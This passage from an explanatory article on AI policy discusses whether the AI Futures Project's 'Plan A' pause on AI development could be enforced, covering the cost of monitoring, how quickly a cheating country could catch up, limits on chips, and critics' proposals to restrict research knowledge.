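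At the cost Gan assumes, the countries would not pay for enough monitoring if a cheater could catch up in less than 6.9 months. A follower whose research became five times as fast could catch up in about five months, so the agreement would fail from the start. If monitoring cost half as much, the limit would fall to about 3.5 months, and the agreement could survive a fivefold speed-up but not a tenfold one.

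Even without a shift, growing stocks of chips would bring the catch-up time below 6.9 months after about 19 months, and Plan A's pause lasts five years. But in Gan's analysis, a cheater can use its country's whole AI program. Under Plan A, inspectors would know where nearly all the chips were, so a cheater could use only the few they had missed.

### Would limits on chips still work?

The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement, according to a reply quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. In a list of open research questions, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make the takeoff about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to eight. The takeoff is the period in which AI increasingly takes over AI research. Gan's 18 months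 from 0 to 1 cover the main part of it.

Extending that estimate gives a rough idea of how a more efficient method would help a secret project. A shortfall of 30 times would make the project about 14 times slower, so the 18 months would become 21 years. The table shows what happens if a new method gives the project more from each chip:

| Gain in efficiency | Remaining shortfall in compute | Time from 0 to 1 |
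|---|---|---|
| None | 30 times | About 21 years |
| 10 times | 3 times | About 3.5 years |
| 30 times | None | 18 months |

The calculation excludes other improvements that might leak to the project and any chips it might add later. The first row is still consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report that a secret project would need more than a decade. In the second row, inspectors would have several years to find the project. In the third, limits on chips would no longer make the project slower than a leading laboratory was before the agreement.

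A much more efficient method would also make inspections less useful. Astral Codex Ten warns that if a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and no country could verify that another was complying. Partly for this reason, Plan A has a time limit. It is supposed to solve alignment before cheaper chips and better algorithms make the agreement impossible to enforce.

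One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks this could happen much sooner. Like Byrnes, the critic expects researchers to find a learning method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and argues that Plan A does too little to stop them. The AI Futures Project replied elsewhere that large jumps in architecture that work with little compute have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. It estimates about a 10 percent chance that a secret project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

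If the agreement collapsed, a new architecture could be more dangerous than it would have been without Plan A. Openness would have left no country or company with much of a lead to spend on safety. There would also be far more chips in the world, because most AI progress under Plan A comes from them. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, calls these chips "dry tinder". Without the limits on research, companies could quickly use them to develop stronger AI, and a more efficient method would get more out of each chip.

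Limiting chips instead would leave fewer for a new method to run on. A participant in the same discussion thinks that heavy restrictions on the chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, while research on algorithms continues. Such restrictions would also keep a follower short of chips for longer. But they would not prevent the discovery of a method that needs very few chips, and continued research might bring that discovery closer.

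The critic proposed restricting the knowledge itself by requiring security clearances for researchers and making it a crime to spread their results. The United States and China would also place officials and researchers in each other's laboratories so that each country could see what the other was doing. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method and could use it secretly, using too few chips for the other to notice. The critic agreed that this would still be extremely dangerous and said the restrictions were mainly meant to delay the discovery of such a method.
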